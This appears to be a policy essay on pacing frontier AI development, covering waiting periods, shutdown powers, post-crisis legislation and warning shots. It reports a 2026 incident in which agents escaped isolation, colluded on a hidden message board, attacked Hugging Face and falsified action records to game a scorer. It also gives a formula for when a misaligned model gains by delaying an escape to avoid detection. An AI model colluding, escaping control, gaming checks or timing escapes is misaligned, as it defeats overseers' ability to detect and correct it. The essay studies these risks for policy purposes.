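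That condition is easier to meet for mild restrictions. If an incident adds two months of waiting, a false alarm delays the company's research somewhat, while a missed danger could let a model sabotage its successor. A total shutdown would cut off every customer, so a false alarm would do far more harm. This is a reason to make longer waits automatic but leave shutdowns to an official. An escaped model that is still spreading is an exception, since waiting for an official's decision could make the shutdown useless.

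Discretionary powers and automatic rules can also be abused in different ways. An official with discretion can go easy on a friendly company or punish a critic. An automatic rule leaves less room for that, but it gives companies more reason to hide incidents or describe them so that they fall outside the rule's definition. Outsiders could exploit the rule too. If the law suspended a model whenever somebody found a way around its safeguards, a competitor could take the model off the market by finding one.

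### One combined rule, day by day

The following rule is invented for illustration. Companies must report any serious incident within 48 hours. A serious incident occurs when a frontier model breaks into computers outside its test environment or interferes with a command to shut it down.

1. **Default wait.** A company may not use a new frontier model for AI research until 60 days after it finishes training the model.
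2. **Longer wait.** Once a company reports a serious incident, or a regulator finds that one has occurred, the wait becomes 120 days. This applies to all the company's models that are still waiting and to any that it trains before a review restores the default.
3. **Suspension.** The Commerce Secretary may order the company to stop running the model involved for 30 days. The order lapses unless an independent panel confirms it, and the Secretary may not issue another on the same facts.
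4. **Review.** The regulator reviews the longer wait when investigators finish their work. The long-stop date is 180 days after the incident, when the review takes place even if they have not finished. The wait then returns to 60 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it at 120.

The longer wait is a pre-committed response, and the suspension is a standby authority. Suppose a company finishes training Model A on day 0.

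| Day | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The default wait starts | Model A may do AI research from day 60 |
| 20 | Model A breaks into a hospital's server during a test | Nothing changes until somebody reports it |
| 22 | The company reports the break-in | Model A must now wait until day 120 |
| 23 | The Secretary suspends Model A | Only investigators may run it, until day 53 |
| 41 | Investigators find the gap in the test network but cannot explain why the model attacked a hospital | The company closes the gap |
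| 50 | The panel declines to confirm the suspension because the company has closed the gap | The order will lapse on day 53 |
| 53 | The suspension lapses | The company may test and sell Model A, but not use it for AI research |
| 100 | The company finishes training Model B | Model B must wait until day 220 |
| 120 | Model A's wait ends | The company may use it for AI research |
| 200 | The long-stop date arrives before investigators finish | The regulator reviews the wait and restores the 60-day default |

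By the review, 100 days of Model B's wait have already passed, so the company may use the model at once, 20 days earlier than expected. Without the long-stop date, a slow investigation could have kept the longer wait in place indefinitely.

The longer wait matters most between days 53 and 120. The panel has found no reason to keep the model switched off, but nobody yet knows why it attacked the hospital. The default rule would have let the company put it to work on day 60, a week after the suspension lapsed. The combined rule gives researchers 67 days after the suspension to study the model before it can influence its successor.

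The default wait also limits the harm from some mistakes. If the hospital turns out to have agreed to take part in the test, and the regulator withdraws its finding on day 40, Model A's wait goes back to 60 days. The false alarm then doesn't delay AI research with the model, although the suspension stops the company's own tests for 17 days. If the Secretary never acts, the longer wait applies anyway.

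Reporting deadlines are crucial. If the break-in happened on day 50 and the company had 15 days to report it, the report might not arrive until day 65, five days after the company could have started using the model for research. With a 48-hour deadline, it would arrive by day 52. If the first incident happened on day 90, the longer wait would come too late for Model A, and only a suspension could stop research with the model.

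The example also shows a weakness. On day 120 the company may use Model A even though its behavior remains unexplained, because the longer wait is still a calendar rule. A stricter drafter could add an exit condition requiring an explanation first. That would protect against a model nobody understands, but it might keep the model out of research permanently.

### Abuse, hesitation and false comfort

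Critics of emergency powers can point to the Fable 5 directive as evidence that officials will act without properly explaining themselves. A good statute would make that harder. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put the burden of proof on the Secretary, and its emergency power would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June directive cited national security, and an official who wanted to avoid a hearing could cite it again unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against AI models. An order that lapses after 30 days at least limits the damage, provided that officials cannot reissue it.

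Officials may also be too timid to use the power. If a Secretary shuts down a model that millions of people rely on, those people will notice at once, but nobody may ever know whether the order prevented a disaster. California's version could add delay, because its shutdown power applies when a company refuses to contain the problem, and a company can spend days promising to contain it. The main remedy is the automatic part of a combined rule, but legislators could also require an official who doesn't issue an order to publish the reasons within a few days of a serious incident.

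Even an order issued quickly may fail if nobody has tried the shutdown before. The Fable 5 episode was an accidental test, which Anthropic passed, but the company was cooperating and the models were not resisting. California's panel would make developers show that they can shut down large systems in an emergency. Lieu's bill would require companies to keep that ability, under rules due 90 days after enactment, and would fine those that did not up to $2 million a day. Regular drills would reveal forgotten copies or staff who lack the right passwords, but would reveal much less about whether a model that behaved well in the drill would resist a real shutdown.

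A more basic worry among some advocates of pacing is that legislators will pass an emergency power and consider the problem solved. Companies may accept the power because it barely restricts them until somebody uses it. Westover's criticism of planning to brake near the edge of a cliff also applies, since a standby power is a plan to brake later. Supporters of a combined rule reply that its calendar part starts slowing companies down immediately. That answers the objection only if the wait is long enough to matter. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, so somebody who thinks the world needs a delay of several years would consider the illustrative rule far too weak, whatever emergency powers came with it.

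Companies have more reason to bargain away the fixed waiting period than any other part of the law. If legislators dropped it in exchange for a strong emergency shutdown power, the law would do nothing to slow development before an emergency. Even if one bill included both, a later Congress could repeal the waiting period before it took effect if it was set to start after the shutdown power. A drafter who wants to keep both would have them take effect on the same day.

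## What political will after a crisis produces

Waiting periods and shutdown powers both require legislation, and many supporters of incident triggers expect a crisis to persuade legislators to pass it. Supporters of fixed schedules would rather pass a modest rule now, because they fear that a law written in alarm may be too weak, address the wrong danger, or last only until people stop worrying. Both sides can cite history, since some disasters led to strict laws that nobody could pass beforehand and others led to pledges that changed little.

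### Warnings and international agreements

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, examined when a warning leads governments to sign an international agreement. It counts any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to policymakers and the public, so a scientific discovery or a new product can qualify as well as an accident. Its main cases are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer, and COVID-19. It chose well-documented events that people often cite in debates about AI and that led to different amounts of cooperation. After comparing their histories, it concluded that an agreement is more likely when five conditions already hold:

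- A trusted institution has the expertise to draft a treaty and can bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A technical or policy solution is ready to use.

The table adds some events that the newsletter discusses only briefly.

| Warning | International result | Approximate time to result |
|---|---|---|
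| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | 3 years |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty | 2 years |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger international health regulations | 2 years |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, binding but without enforcement powers | 5 years |
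| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Non-binding summit declarations | 1 year |

Chernobyl produced binding agreements fastest. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Fallout spread from Ukraine and Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany. Within five months, governments agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping those affected.

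They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. Its staff knew how to draft treaties, both Cold War blocs trusted its experts, and the Soviet Union was already a member. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its process was unusually fast. The Option Space argues that two conventions in five months would have been far less likely outside the IAEA.

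However, both conventions deal with what governments do after an accident, and neither limits how reactors are designed or run. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the explosion. Chernobyl therefore quickly led to something like mandatory incident reporting, but rules on the dangerous activity itself, which is what a pacing rule would be for AI, took much longer.

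The Three Mile Island accident produced no treaty. On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Pennsylvania plant. Almost no radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Other governments asked for information and sent observers, but they saw no reason to negotiate because the harm had stayed inside the United States and American regulators could fix the faults. The IAEA responded by offering safety reviews to countries that requested them.

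The accident had larger effects inside the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning. By December 1979, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and shared each one's performance with the other members. Utilities canceled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The accident was only one cause, since electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing was expensive, but it helped slow the industry for decades even though no law set a pace.

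After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world copied the voluntary institute. A warning that doesn't lead to an agreement can still produce something useful for responding to the next warning.

The ozone treaty took the longest to prepare. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, and the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, a UN body had built a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer, had profitable substitutes to sell. The resulting Montreal Protocol followed a design that the newsletter calls "start-and-strengthen". Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the 1990s, then tightened the schedule in 1990 to a complete phase-out. This is close to a combined pacing rule, with dated limits that governments can tighten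 as they learn more.

COVID-19 did far more damage than any of the other events, yet the agreement that followed is weak. Governments spent over three years negotiating it, the United States stayed out, and the parties left questions about sharing pathogens unresolved. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but disputes over the virus's origin and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder.

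These comparisons can only suggest which conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the newsletter has four main cases. Events that people still cite are also more likely than forgotten ones to have had large consequences. Fukushima may be the most informative comparison. It had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was just as available in 2011, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan, so having the right institution was not enough.

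The results also depend on what counts as success. The newsletter classifies the response to SARS as a revision of existing rules rather than a new treaty, but the revised regulations bind the WHO's members. It describes its conclusions as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

### What legislatures do after disasters

Domestic legislation is in some ways a closer comparison, because a single country can pass a pacing law without a treaty. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards and reorganized agencies. The book suggests that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, so that officials learn what went wrong before they choose a remedy.

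A crisis can produce a strong law, as the Exxon Valdez spill did. Birkland credits the spill with ending a 14-year deadlock. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The law required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones, like the Exxon Valdez, by 2015. Engineers already knew how to build double hulls, so legislators did not have to invent a solution.

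It can be harder to judge whether a strong law also addresses the right problem, because people may disagree about what the incident revealed. After an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany closed its oldest reactors and set dates for closing the rest by the end of 2022. Critics thought the country was responding to a risk it didn't share, since German reactors faced no comparable tsunami. Chancellor Angela Merkel drew the broader lesson that even a technologically advanced country could misjudge a rare risk.

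In both cases, the incident created the political will that legislators needed to pass a calendar rule. Advocates of a fixed schedule for AI may therefore still need a crisis to get one.

Laws written after a crisis can also weaken once the crisis is over. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crash of 2008, put American banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018, only eight years later, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. Regulators had kept some discretion over banks of that size, so the higher threshold was not the only reason its supervision was weak.

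### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 provide a test case involving AI itself. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

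METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would read the records of their actions to check whether they had solved the tasks properly, so they also researched ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check.

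Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records to analyze and relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits it considered, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

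Despite these limits, the public had an outside account of the incident 46 days after the attack began, but only because OpenAI let the investigators in. So a clear cause, one of the five conditions in The Option Space, was largely present.

Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

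### What followed, and what was binding

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The table lists the main responses over the next four months and what each committed anyone to do.

| Date | Response | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | None; the signers ask for government support |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators |
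| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight |
| 29 September | A senator blocks an AI safety bill | None |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI must answer in court under existing law |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | None until legislators act |

None of these responses created a new legal duty. On every date in the table, companies were subject to the same state laws as before the break-in, and no federal statute limited the pace of AI development. Those state laws included California's SB 53, but the incident did not meet its reporting threshold. The main federal program for testing new models was voluntary, and the incident had not prompted it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that President Trump had ordered it in June, weeks before the attack.

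The Senate came closest to acting in September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. According to Stan, negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

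By the 16th, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time before the midterm elections on 3 November. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek approval for a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. He thought it was the only bill with a realistic chance in the near term.

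On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate held no vote, so the objection doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Cruz was negotiating a separate AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Those talks were at a standstill 19 days after Gold had reported momentum, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

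The White House chose self-regulation. On the day of Cruz's objection, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
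2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

The accord also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This wording closely follows that year's incidents, but nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord mentions that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credits Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu also mentions a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI's leaders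 had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first hacks. If the report is right, a company's internal controls can fail because managers ignore them, which is a reason to let someone outside the company enforce them.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. According to Stan, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Officials added these deadlines to a promise that an incident had helped to produce, but they set no penalty for missing them.

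Congressional leaders offered nothing stronger. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

California went further and sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. If the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to take more care, but the case concerns past conduct and would not limit how fast they develop AI. The recommendations published two days later include a cap on recursive self-improvement, which goes well beyond preventing another break-in.

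### How much the incident changed

People who expect crises to produce rules can point to how quickly influential people responded. Employees of rival companies signed a joint letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By the end of November, the head of one of those companies was calling for a legal speed limit, and the largest American state was considering a cap. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

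It is harder to tell how much of this the break-in caused. The employees asked for ways to pace automated AI development, a subject that had worried AI companies before July. Anthropic had published its own figures on it in June. If the employees had been responding only to the attack, they would more likely have asked for better isolation of test environments. The letter's organizers gathered over 1,100 signatures within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, so they may have started work earlier. The break-in may have persuaded more people to sign, but nobody knows how many would have signed without it.

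Amodei names the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind, but he puts the faster pace of AI progress first. He also denied that any security incident had caused Anthropic's training delay. The California lawsuit is the only response in the table that clearly would not have happened without the break-in.

The response looks much weaker when judged by binding limits on AI development. The incident most resembles Three Mile Island, which also did little physical damage and frightened many people. In both cases, the industry promised to inspect itself. But the nuclear institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant, whereas no agency can penalize an AI company for breaking the accord. The nuclear industry's record therefore gives less reason for optimism about voluntary AI audits than it might seem to.

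Most of The Option Space's conditions were also missing. Several bills were ready, but no international body had the standing the IAEA had in 1986, the damage was too small to give many governments a shared grievance, and the White House and Congress disagreed on what to do. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. A more destructive incident might overcome that intransigence, but people who want to prevent such an incident cannot rely on one to get their law passed.

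Only 138 days had passed between OpenAI's disclosure and 6 December, which is the strongest reason not to call the test a failure yet. After Chernobyl, governments took about 150 days to agree on rules for reporting accidents. After the Exxon Valdez, Congress took 17 months to pass a law that changed how companies built ships. The election also interrupted the Senate's work for reasons unrelated to AI. So far, though, the evidence favors those who would rather not wait for a crisis. The break-in quickly produced promises and proposals, but the only proposals that would slow AI development still need the support of legislators whose attention may move elsewhere.

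### What would settle it

California is the clearest test, because its legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December. They usually finish the year's bills in September, and the governor decides on them by mid-October. A law in autumn 2027 would come about 15 months after the break-in, slightly less time than the Oil Pollution Act took.

The content of the law would matter as much as its passage. If California adopts only faster incident reports and an emergency shutdown power, it will address what happened in July but not the pace of development. A cap on recursive self-improvement would show that legislators can use an incident to regulate a more general danger. If the law passes but loses its cap two years later, or if Congress overrides it, that would support the view that political will fades before it can do much good.

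Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. If they reintroduce the same provisions and committees vote on them, the September stall will look more like a delay caused by the election. If the new versions keep the emergency powers but drop the limits on capability growth, that will be evidence against relying on a crisis to produce a pacing law.

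Another serious incident would make the evidence harder to interpret. If an AI system caused many deaths in the spring of 2027 and California passed a cap that autumn, supporters of incident triggers could say that crises produce strong rules. Supporters of fixed schedules could reply that the July break-in was enough warning for legislators to act before anyone died.

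## Whether a warning comes early enough

Even a crisis that persuades legislators can come too late for their law to help. An incident or indicator trigger prevents harm only if

n + d + f < L,

where L is the lead time and the response time has three parts: n for noticing the warning, d for deciding on a restriction and f for putting it into force. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because the restriction must also work, but missing it guarantees failure.

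A calendar rule already in force doesn't depend on a warning coming early enough, because legislators made the decision before any warning arrived. But they still have to pass the rule early enough, and many of them may want a warning first.

### Why lead time shrinks

Lead time depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that a restriction comes too late once models can finish tasks k times as long as the models that gave the warning could. If task length doubles every T months, then

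L = T × log₂ k.

For k = 8, which is three doublings, the lead time was 21 months when task length doubled every seven months. Now that task length doubles about every four months, the lead time is 12 months. A government that needs 15 months to respond would have had six months to spare at the old rate but would be three months late at the new one.

Lead time could shrink much further if AI takes over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Better AI supplies more research labor, but each further improvement takes more labor to find. If r is above 1, the added labor more than offsets the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range once AI did all AI research,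 and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. At that speed, a lead time of one year at today's pace would shrink to about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Companies might run short of data or of computing power for experiments, and training a frontier model can take three months or more. AI could also speed up some defenses. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of their AI systems. In biology, AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient, while the virus spreads on its own.

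Normal policymaking would be too slow for such an acceleration, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Sarma and colleagues point out a similar problem in economic policy, where a government can wait for measurable job losses before acting only if the disruption unfolds over years.

Governments can also shorten their response time without knowing what the warning will be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends building a general ability to respond instead of trying to predict each crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. For a pacing rule, this ability might be a tested way to pause AI research in a data center while other work there continues. That would reduce f whether the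 warning was a hack or a test score.

### The timing of the July break-in

The Hugging Face attack shows how long each stage of a response can take. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in and began containing it on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice suspicious activity, and it began containment a day later. The agents had already succeeded by then, so the response could only help prevent a later attack.

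Lieu's bill came within two days of the disclosure, but in September Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote on the Senate bill would have to wait until after the election.

Amodei gave a rough idea of the lead time in a September essay, where he worried that more capable agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Counting from the essay, that means between March and September 2027. The table compares those dates with the progress of legislation.

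| Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 6 December 2026 | There is still no binding rule |
| 234 | 12 March 2027 | Amodei's 6 months end |
| 418 | 12 September 2027 | Amodei's 12 months end |
| 529 | 1 January 2028 | A California law from the 2027 session would normally take effect |
| 713 | 3 July 2028 | Most of the SAFE AI Act would start, if it became law on 3 January 2027 |

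By 6 December, governments had used 59% of the shorter period and a third of the longer one. California's law would take effect 111 days after even the longer period ended, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 295 days after. Only provisions that start almost immediately, such as that bill's emergency powers, could take effect in time.

Amodei was describing a worry and gave no odds. Companies might make their agents better behaved before then. He also expected the possible damage to keep growing afterwards, so a late restriction could still prevent something worse. But a restriction must be in force before anyone runs the dangerous agents, so the lead time may be shorter than his figures imply. The date of the first usable warning is also debatable. In June, a month before the break-in, Amodei had written that serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow the hacking risks that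 Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed. Anyone who counts from that revelation instead of the break-in will conclude that governments have wasted more time.

A standby power could fit easily into either period. The Commerce Department sent its June order to Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported the company's compliance before 2 a.m. on Saturday, Washington time. Those hours cover only f, because officials had already noticed the problem and decided what to do.

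Suppose a company takes eight days to notice a break-in, as OpenAI did, and two more to report it, and an official suspends the model a day later. The whole response takes 11 days, less than 5% of the 234 days in the table. That is short enough even for a lead time of five weeks, but longer than the three days the agents needed to break into Hugging Face. Most of the 11 days pass before the company notices the break-in, so better monitoring inside companies would save more time than faster officials.

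### Four rules in three invented futures

Suppose that a company finishes training a dangerous model on day 0. Without a pacing rule, the company would start using it for AI research on day 10. The model would then secretly make its successors loyal to itself, and nobody could undo the damage. A restriction has to be in force before that research starts. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

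- All four rules are already law.
- The calendar rule makes the company wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research.
- The incident trigger and the indicator trigger each stop AI research with new models 30 days after a warning. The restriction then lasts until researchers have found and fixed the fault.
- If the test works, an earlier model crosses the indicator's threshold 60 days before day 0.
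- The combined rule consists of the 60-day wait and the incident trigger.

In the scenario with an early, mild incident, an older model escapes from a test 200 days before day 0 and does little damage. In the scenario with a late, severe incident, the dangerous model itself disables a hospital's network during testing on day 5. In the last scenario, no incident occurs before the catastrophe.

| Future | Calendar rule | Incident trigger | Indicator trigger | Combined rule |
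|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mild incident | Delays harm by 50 days | In time, with 180 days to spare | In time by 40 days, if the test works | In time, with 230 days to spare |
| Late severe incident | Delays harm by 50 days | 25 days late | In time by 40 days, if the test works | In time, with 25 days to spare |
| No incident | Delays harm by 50 days | Never takes effect | In time by 40 days, if the test works | Delays harm by 50 days |

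The calendar rule gives the same result every time because it doesn't respond to events. It prevents the harm only if testers find the fault during the extra 50 days and the company then chooses to hold the model back.

After an early mild incident, the incident trigger succeeds because we assume that the law counts mild incidents and that the restriction is still in force 200 days later. A law that counted only deaths or large losses would not be triggered. The assumption that the trigger is already law matters even more. If legislators started work only after the incident and needed 450 days (about 15 months), the restriction would take effect on day 250, 240 days too late.

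After a late severe incident, the result depends on whether the waiting period is longer than the response time. The restriction takes effect on day 35, while the 60-day wait is still keeping the model away from AI research. With a 30-day wait, the combined rule would be five days late. The wait gives more time to respond, but only to dangers that arise from the forbidden use. It doesn't help the hospital, and it wouldn't stop a model from escaping during the tests.

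If there is no incident, everything depends on the test. Let t be the chance that the test reveals the danger in time, and w the chance that a usable incident happens early enough for the combined rule. The indicator trigger is then more likely to prevent the harm if t is greater than w. With t at 70% and w at 60%, a law containing both triggers and the wait would succeed 88% of the time if the two kinds of warning were independent:

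1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88.

The test and the incident trigger probably aren't independent, since a model that can hide its abilities from testers can probably avoid causing incidents too. In the worst case, the incident trigger would work only when the test had already worked, so the law would succeed 70% of the time.

### The dispute over warning shots

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean a limited disaster or a scare that could lead people to act before something worse happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against relying on one in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

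They doubt that a warning would be clear. By August 2025, models had lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and most people were unconcerned. Each repetition is less newsworthy, even if the model tries a little harder. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so it may do nothing unmistakably alarming while people can still stop it.

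Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. They think nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence, so any disaster that leaves people able to respond must come from a weaker system. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI's help, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They might even say that the terrorist had fooled the model only because the model was too stupid.

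Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main example of a wasted warning. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic drew the world's attention, and researchers could not rule out a laboratory leak, but governments did not ban such work worldwide. By contrast, the September 11 attacks led the United States to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided people in many governments are ready to push for one.

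Engineers may not know what to fix even after a warning that people take seriously. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies don't understand their models well enough to learn from failure in this way. If they are right, a restriction that ends only when an incident has been explained could last a very long time.

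The events of 2026 support only part of their case. The break-in drew a substantial public response, and METR's investigators reconstructed in detail what the agents were trying to do. But the reconstruction doesn't explain which part of the training made the agents behave that way, and no binding limit on AI development followed.

Other people think warnings are already common. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies are giving agents more work and more access to computers, so these failures should become harder to ignore. People who hold this view can still accept that a pacing rule should work without a warning, just as engineers design for failures they don't expect.

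A misaligned model might deliberately avoid giving any warning. Suppose that an attempt to escape now would succeed with probability p₀, and a later attempt with the higher probability p₁, but that there is a probability q that the company replaces the model first. The model does better by waiting if

(1 − q)p₁ > p₀.

If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding now (p₀) and a 60% chance later (p₁), the model should wait unless its chance of being replaced first is above 83%. Frequent replacement could therefore provoke clumsy early attempts, which would serve as warnings. But a model that expects its successor to share its goals loses little by being replaced, so it can still wait.

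### Which warnings might move policy

Some advocates of an immediate halt to AI development have graded possible warning events on seven points: whether the event is likely, comes in time, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly, surprises people, is visibly due to AI, and turns people against further AI development. The table gives the main strengths and weaknesses they see.

| Possible warning | Why it might lead to limits on AI | Why it might not |
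|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | It would be sudden and terrifying | Investigators might never prove AI's role, and people might want more AI to fight disease |
| Better military targeting or drones | A sudden leap could alarm defense officials | Much of the evidence is secret, and success encourages investment |
| Armed robots confronting civilians | The footage would be shocking | Their use has spread gradually, and people might blame the police or the manufacturers |
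| A cyberattack on critical infrastructure | It would disrupt daily life, and AI's role might be fairly easy to detect | People are used to cyberattacks, and defenders want better AI too |

Those who made these comparisons think it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. Past cyberattacks suggest that the response to an attack depends more on visible disruption than on technical skill. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which drew little attention abroad outside the security community. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but the operator shut the pipeline down, and Americans faced fuel shortages and queues for gasoline.

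The Hugging Face attack does well on several of the seven points. It was sudden, AI agents clearly carried it out, and it surprised even an investigator, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote about it for Planned Obsolescence. But it hurt nobody, and most people would not have noticed it without the news coverage.

Warnings can also push governments to go faster. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and education to catch up. A frightening demonstration of Chinese AI might have a similar effect.

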